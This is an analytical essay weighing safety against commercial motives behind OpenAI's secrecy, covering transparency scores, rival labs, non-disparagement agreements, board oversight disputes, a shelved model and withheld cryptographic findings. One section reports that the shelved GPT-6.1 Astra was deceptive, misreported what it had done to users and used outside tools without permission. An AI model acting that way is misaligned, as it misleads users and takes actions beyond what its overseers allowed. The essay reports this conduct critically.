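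The number of points in each group is weak evidence of how much each motive mattered. The index has one question about releasing model weights, although weights matter most for misuse, and 12 about acquiring data. Some zeros also reflect partial disclosure. For example, OpenAI described a programme that gives researchers up to $1,000 of free access, but earned no point because it didn't publish its criteria for choosing them.

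OpenAI's disclosures are more favourable to the safety explanation. The company earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards, well above the average. Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. They also point out that reporting risks can expose a company to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about money would have some reason to withhold its test results. It might still publish them to reassure customers and regulators.

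OpenAI also gave early versions of o3 to government safety institutes in the United States and Britain and to METR, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous abilities. Such sharing barely affects a public score. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that developers increasingly share information privately. Private sharing is a sensible way to handle dangerous details, but it prevents everyone else from checking them.

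### Companies with other structures and beliefs

If the capped-profit company and the Microsoft deal made OpenAI secretive, companies with neither should be more open. Anthropic is the company most similar to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a for-profit company, so it never converted from a nonprofit. Like OpenAI, it warns about dangerous AI, depends on outside investors and sells access to models whose weights it keeps private.

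OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions in 2025. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, which were for a bug bounty and a policy on deleting users' data. On 27 questions, Anthropic gave the same reason for disclosing nothing, "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This may be a stock phrase rather than a reason chosen for each question, but the absence of safety is striking for a company so vocal about it. The comparison suggests that OpenAI's restructuring wasn't necessary for this pattern of secrecy, but it isn't evidence against commercial motives in general.

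Google DeepMind didn't need outside investors, because Google could pay for its models from advertising. Google still kept the weights of Gemini 2.5 private and scored only six points more than OpenAI. It acknowledged withholding information on 30 questions and was more specific than Anthropic about why. It argued that exact figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its approach and help "bad actors" work out more of it. Secrecy therefore doesn't require a need to raise capital either, though Google does have shareholders and a cloud business.

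Neither comparison controls for the belief that AI is dangerous. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reducing large-scale risks was an important motivation for the founders of all three companies. If that belief had made all three secretive, their records would look much as they do now.

Meta is a better test, because it is less associated with warnings of catastrophe and doesn't depend on selling models. It released the weights of Llama 4, which shows that a company with other income can afford to give a leading model away. But its index score almost halved between 2024 and 2025, and it published no technical report on Llama 4. Criminals could already download the model, so Meta can't have withheld those details to keep it from them. Competition and lawsuits are likelier reasons. Wan and colleagues write that copyright cases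 discourage companies from discussing their data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Only Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for resources. Midjourney makes images, so few people would worry about its model helping someone build a biological weapon. Mistral, a French company, had released earlier models with open weights but kept those of Medium 3 private, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Neither company is known for warning about AI catastrophe. Evidently, a developer can have reasons other than fear of dangerous AI to hide its data and computing power.

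Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept its weights private and scored 72. It disclosed how much computing power and energy it used and said its model cost $7–8 million. A company can therefore protect its weights, for whatever reason, and still disclose most other information. Business customers may ask for such details more often than chatbot users. Writer may also have risked less than OpenAI by disclosing them, since competitors could probably learn less from such a cheap model.

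Safe Superintelligence has published very little about its work, although it has no products on sale. Sutskever founded it in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The index hasn't scored the company because it leaves out those that haven't released a model. Sutskever has argued for secrecy on safety grounds since 2016, but the company also has investors, and its value depends largely on ideas that a competitor could use. Its example shows that an AI company can be secretive without current sales to protect. The secrecy could still serve to protect the company's value, keep a lead, prevent harm, or some combination of these.

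### Open weights with less dangerous training data

Developers can release a model's weights and still try to reduce its danger by removing harmful material from its training data. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, removing about half of some biology data, but it made no substantial difference. Someone with the weights could also train some of the missing knowledge back in.

A developer worried about misuse therefore has an alternative to keeping its weights private, but that one result is little evidence that OpenAI could safely have released its best models this way. Publishing weights can also have a commercial motive, since a company trying to catch up can use free weights to win users from better-known competitors.

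### Prices, bonds and safety research

Openness can be expensive for a company that sells models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open-weight models cost customers 70–90% less than closed models of similar ability. Part of the gap may reflect customers paying more for reliability or a familiar name, but it gives a rough idea of how much a company could lose by publishing its weights.

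Björkegren's own study compares yields on US government bonds, the annual return investors get for holding them, in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases. The releases ran from late 2022 to 2025; 23 had open weights and 24 were closed. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. A second analysis that accounted for overlapping windows found slightly larger effects. Whether a model was open or closed predicted the direction of the change in yields better than its performance did, and it made little difference whether an open model was Chinese.

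This pattern has several possible explanations. Investors may think open releases make extreme outcomes, either great abundance or catastrophe, more likely and closed releases make them less likely. Open models might instead lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up. Or the timing may be a coincidence, since the method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds. Björkegren stresses that the data are limited.

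The study is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives however it is read, because bond yields don't show whether investors reward a company for secrecy. Share prices would be more relevant. There were hints that shares in American technology companies did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

Delaney and colleagues studied the incentive to publish safety research. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them by topic. About 39% concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% concerned interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. They found no papers on controlling models that developers don't trust, or on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

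They then asked how each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company would have good reason to work on it even if it cared little about safety. This doesn't show that commercial motives determined the topics, because researchers may also have chosen methods that worked.

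Delaney and colleagues also list reasons why a company might not publish safety research. Attackers could learn how to get around a safeguard. Competitors and foreign governments could use the findings to build more capable models. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to share more safety research is hard to check because a single finding can be both a safety technique and a trade secret. Delaney and colleagues counted only published papers, so they couldn't tell how many findings the companies withheld.

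### Did the whole industry close?

Two studies of academic conferences suggest that companies became slightly less prominent in published research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas caution that the decline needn't mean companies were withdrawing from research, because they may have published elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, mostly publishes through its own channels.

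*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. But the number of papers grew tenfold over the whole period, so companies could have published more even as their share fell.

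The rest of the field became more open as OpenAI became more secretive. The share of papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% to 64%, and from 2018 papers with industry authors documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped submitting the work closest to their products while still publishing research that no longer gave them a competitive advantage. That would fit a commercial motive, but the study didn't examine what the companies withheld.

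Records of the models themselves show a larger change. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) analysed 418 models released from 2018 to early 2025. About three-quarters of those released in 2019 had open licences and downloadable weights. That share fell sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has not since risen above about half. Documentation peaked in 2020, and by 2024 about two in five new models were released without a stated size.

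Companies that had never been nonprofits, and had no capped profits or contract with Microsoft, also withheld their models, which makes OpenAI's restructuring a less convincing explanation for its secrecy. Like OpenAI, these companies had products that customers would pay for and competitors could copy, and some also feared what those products might do.

However, the industry's record isn't fully independent of OpenAI's. Few organisations were releasing such models before 2021, so a handful of decisions could change the percentages a lot, and OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 private was one of the most prominent. Other companies may have copied it after seeing that a closed model could attract customers. An industry trend also can't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, when most new models were still open.

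## Cases where the motives conflict, and the charge that safety was a cover

Keeping a model's weights private can serve both safety and profit, so we can't tell the two motives apart in most of OpenAI's decisions about models. The difference is clearer in a few other decisions, where OpenAI hid things that no criminal could have used or held back things that it could have sold or boasted about. These cases are the best test of the accusation that OpenAI talks about danger to hide ordinary business reasons. Critics made a version of this accusation in 2019, when some wondered whether the warning about GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, as Fortune (2025) recalled.

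### Who makes the charge

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for *MIT Technology Review* and drew on nearly three dozen interviews with employees, former employees and others. She found a "misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates" in private, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). She thought competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's early commitment to transparency, but she did not dismiss its humanitarian mission.

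Hao returned to the subject in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which compares AI companies to empires. She told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book, though Altman had posted about forthcoming books, without naming hers, just before it came out.

In TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter *Big Technology*, explained how a safety argument could work as cover. Sutskever had written in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. Outsiders can't measure how close it is, so OpenAI can always say that it is too close to share its research. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI also had a financial reason never to say that it had achieved AGI. It could therefore stay secretive and profitable as long as it said AGI was close but not yet built.

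Kantrowitz left open whether OpenAI really believed it was close to AGI or was using the claim as cover. Part of his argument is now out of date. Microsoft's exception for AGI ended in April 2026, so OpenAI no longer risks losing Microsoft's business by announcing AGI. But OpenAI still keeps its best models private, and it could use being close to AGI as an excuse just as well without the contract.

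The strongest version of the charge is that OpenAI chose a reason for secrecy that nobody could check, never said what would trigger or end the secrecy, and relaxed it once DeepSeek had made it less profitable. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from twelve former employees, who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

Altman rejects the broader accusation. Testifying in May 2026, he said it was difficult "to even wrap my head around" the idea that OpenAI had tried to steal a charity, and he argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). This defends the company's structure but doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld any particular thing.

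### What "cover" could mean

People who call safety a cover may be making any of three claims, which predict different behaviour.

| Claim | When caution would cost money | When disclosure would be harmless but awkward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders never believed in the danger | They go ahead unless outsiders would punish them | They hide the information |
| They believed in it, but it wasn't decisive | They sometimes hold back, usually with a business reason as well | They hide the information without citing safety |
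| They believed in it and applied it when it suited them | They decide that the danger is tolerable | They hide the information and may cite safety |

The last two are easy to confuse. Verstein's scale, on which reasons with a combined strength of 1 are enough to produce a decision, helps separate them. Suppose that OpenAI's leaders sincerely give some danger a strength of 0.7. That isn't enough by itself to make them keep a model closed or stop a profitable launch. If they instead apply safety when it suits them, the same danger might count for 1.1 when secrecy is profitable and 0.4 when caution would delay a product. This can happen without anyone lying, since people often judge a risk more leniently when they want to take it.

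Sutskever's private 2016 email makes it hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI ever took the danger seriously. Choosing between the other two claims requires cases where the safety and commercial motives conflicted.

### Agreements that silenced departing staff

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases they had seven days to sign. When one person asked for more time, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". When another consulted a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to shut him out of future share sales. Because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, those sales might have been his only way to turn his shares into cash.

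Safety doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted former employees to promise not to criticise it. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can stop them from revealing a dangerous method, but this promise also stops them from saying that OpenAI is careless. They are among the few people who could give the public an informed warning, so a company worried about danger had good reason to leave them free to speak.

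Altman apologised the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained documents with both men's signatures. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the condition. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents their lawyers draft. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, since the condition was in a short letter about this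 subject.

OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry". It removed the promise from its standard papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Altman and Kwon offered no safety reason for the agreements in their apologies. This is consistent with OpenAI not considering safety decisive here, and it counts slightly against the idea that the company cites safety whenever it needs an excuse.

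In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to act on OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which they said could discourage employees from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A month later Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). If the whistleblowers' allegations were right, OpenAI was discouraging reports to the officials that a safety-minded company would want to keep informed.

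The date Kwon gave, 2019, was also the year OpenAI created the capped-profit company. A nonprofit has no shares to take away from its critics, so the restructuring gave OpenAI a way to keep people quiet, whatever its leaders believed about AI. The agreements are much weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods, since the people who write severance papers don't usually decide what to publish about a model.

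### What OpenAI kept from the public and its board

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, the two companies capped its return at 20 times that amount. In a filing quoted by Heath, Musk's lawyers say that OpenAI left the cap out of the announcement at Microsoft's request. There is no safety reason for the omission, but it didn't make OpenAI look better either. OpenAI had already said publicly that its first investors could earn 100 times their stake, so publishing Microsoft's lower cap might have made it look more restrained. Microsoft may have wanted to keep its terms from competitors. The omission shows that OpenAI would withhold information about its own conduct for a partner's convenience, which is common in business but fits poorly with its 2017 promise to share its plans openly.

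The March 2021 investment mattered more, because neither company announced it for 22 months. According to the same filing, the deal widened Microsoft's rights to cover any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, apart from AGI, and let Microsoft place up to ten employees inside OpenAI. During those months, people trying to judge why OpenAI kept its models behind an API didn't know how large a stake Microsoft had in them. Companies often keep investments quiet, and Musk's lawyers selected these details to help his case, but nobody could have used the size of Microsoft's investment to cause harm.

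OpenAI's directors sometimes lacked information too. According to GeekWire's report on their depositions, Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board not being very informed. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

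His handling of safety reviews is harder to excuse. McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to his firing in November 2023, and four of them involved oversight of safety:

- Of the three GPT-4 enhancements that Altman had wrongly described as approved, the joint safety board had approved only one, according to an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
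- He didn't tell the directors that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the joint board's review.
- He said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review, which McCauley called a misrepresentation.
- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner testified that he generally proposed people with commercial startup experience instead.

Toner had already explained Altman's firing publicly in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so she didn't produce her account for Musk's lawyers. But she and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman and had a reason to defend their decision to fire him.

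OpenAI relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company summarized in March 2024. It said that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, led to the firing, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The two accounts are compatible if the directors objected to being misled about the reviews but didn't think any particular product was dangerous.

A laboratory that hides research because it is dangerous still needs someone to check its judgement, and at OpenAI that was the board's job. Misreporting a review to the board weakens that check and does nothing to keep dangerous research from criminals. Money is the obvious alternative explanation, but Altman may instead have wanted to launch quickly or disliked supervision.

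A similar complaint arose over GPT-4o in 2024. Grassley cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing to meet a self-imposed May launch date. If they were right, OpenAI cut short a safety procedure when it became inconvenient, as the third claim predicts. However, the evidence is a secondhand account from unnamed employees.

### The model OpenAI decided not to sell

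Two years later OpenAI made the opposite choice. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

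A company that never believed in the danger would have had a strong incentive to release a more capable model. Zeff called the decision rare for a major AI developer. OpenAI also publicly admitted that its model deceived people. It could have avoided that admission by announcing an ordinary delay, unless the newspaper already had the story.

Commercial motives could also explain the decision. An assistant that misreports its work is a bad product, and a business that gives one access to its files could lose money. Zeff noted that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, so customers were probably already nervous. Regulators and senators had been asking about OpenAI's safety procedures since 2024, and another scandal would have drawn more of their attention.

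OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public, according to The New York Times' *What Elon Musk’s legal clash with Sam Altman is really about*. The planned sale gave OpenAI a reason to wait, because a disaster would frighten investors, and a reason to launch, because it would want to show them growth and a better model than its rivals'. I would not give the sale much weight either way.

OpenAI gave up only several weeks of sales, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It may have known in September that a better version was coming.

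Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company guided by safety would shelve such a model 60% of the time, and one guided only by money would do so 25% of the time, because it would usually patch the problem and launch. If the two motives start out equally likely, the decision to shelve the model raises the probability that safety was the real motive to about 71%. But that decision was about selling access. OpenAI would have kept the model's weights and methods private even if it had launched it, so we can't conclude from this case that safety explains that secrecy.

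### The cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI withheld something closer to ordinary research. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

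The danger of publishing these methods is much easier to see than the danger of publishing GPT-4's size. Someone might use them to read private data before its owners had switched to stronger protection. OpenAI shared the discovery only with people who could organise a defence.

Two months before it withheld mathematical results that could help attackers, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that seemed harmless. In both cases an unreleased model had produced the new mathematics. A company protecting the commercial value of its research would have had no obvious reason to treat the two differently, since either kind of result would advertise the model.

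The statement was still good publicity, because OpenAI could announce that its model had found weaknesses in the internet's defences without giving competitors the method. That resembles the old complaint about GPT-2, but this time an outside body supported the claim. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use.

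Concerns about regulation and reputation could also explain the restraint. Publishing an attack on the internet's cryptography would have angered governments and exposed OpenAI to blame for any resulting harm, and officials may have asked both companies to stay quiet. But these pressures exist because the information is dangerous, so they don't show that safety was a pretext. Of everything OpenAI has withheld, this is what it would most likely have withheld even with nothing to sell.

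The companies plan to finish their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, but the case for secrecy should weaken as they switch. If OpenAI publishes the methods once attackers can no longer do much with them, it will have followed its safety argument both in withholding them and in releasing them.

### A number that rivals could use

OpenAI's willingness to disclose something awkward was put to the test from 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

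Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a passage has four words and the model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice between four equally likely words.

Companies can't agree on a limit unless someone can check how close each of them is to it. But a competitor could also use the perplexity figures. If two companies test their models on the same text, each can see how far ahead or behind it is. Perplexity also tends to fall predictably as developers add computing power, so a rival might estimate how much OpenAI had used, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

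OpenAI used to publish such numbers, as it did for GPT-2. On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published matching figures by 5 December, but one day is far too short to count that against it.

Kaplan also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for successful answers. Such training can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI could reasonably agree with him and drop perplexity, but it would then need to propose something else that outsiders could check.

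Publishing the figures wouldn't prove good faith either, because a company whose model has a low perplexity has a commercial reason to advertise it. A limit would also restrain the leading company first, so a company that was behind could support one for competitive reasons. Figures that embarrassed OpenAI, or that covered its strongest unreleased model, would be more convincing. OpenAI could also give its figures privately to an independent auditor, which would let someone enforce a limit without helping competitors. If OpenAI kept campaigning for limits but refused both publication and a private audit, it would be hard to explain the refusal by safety.
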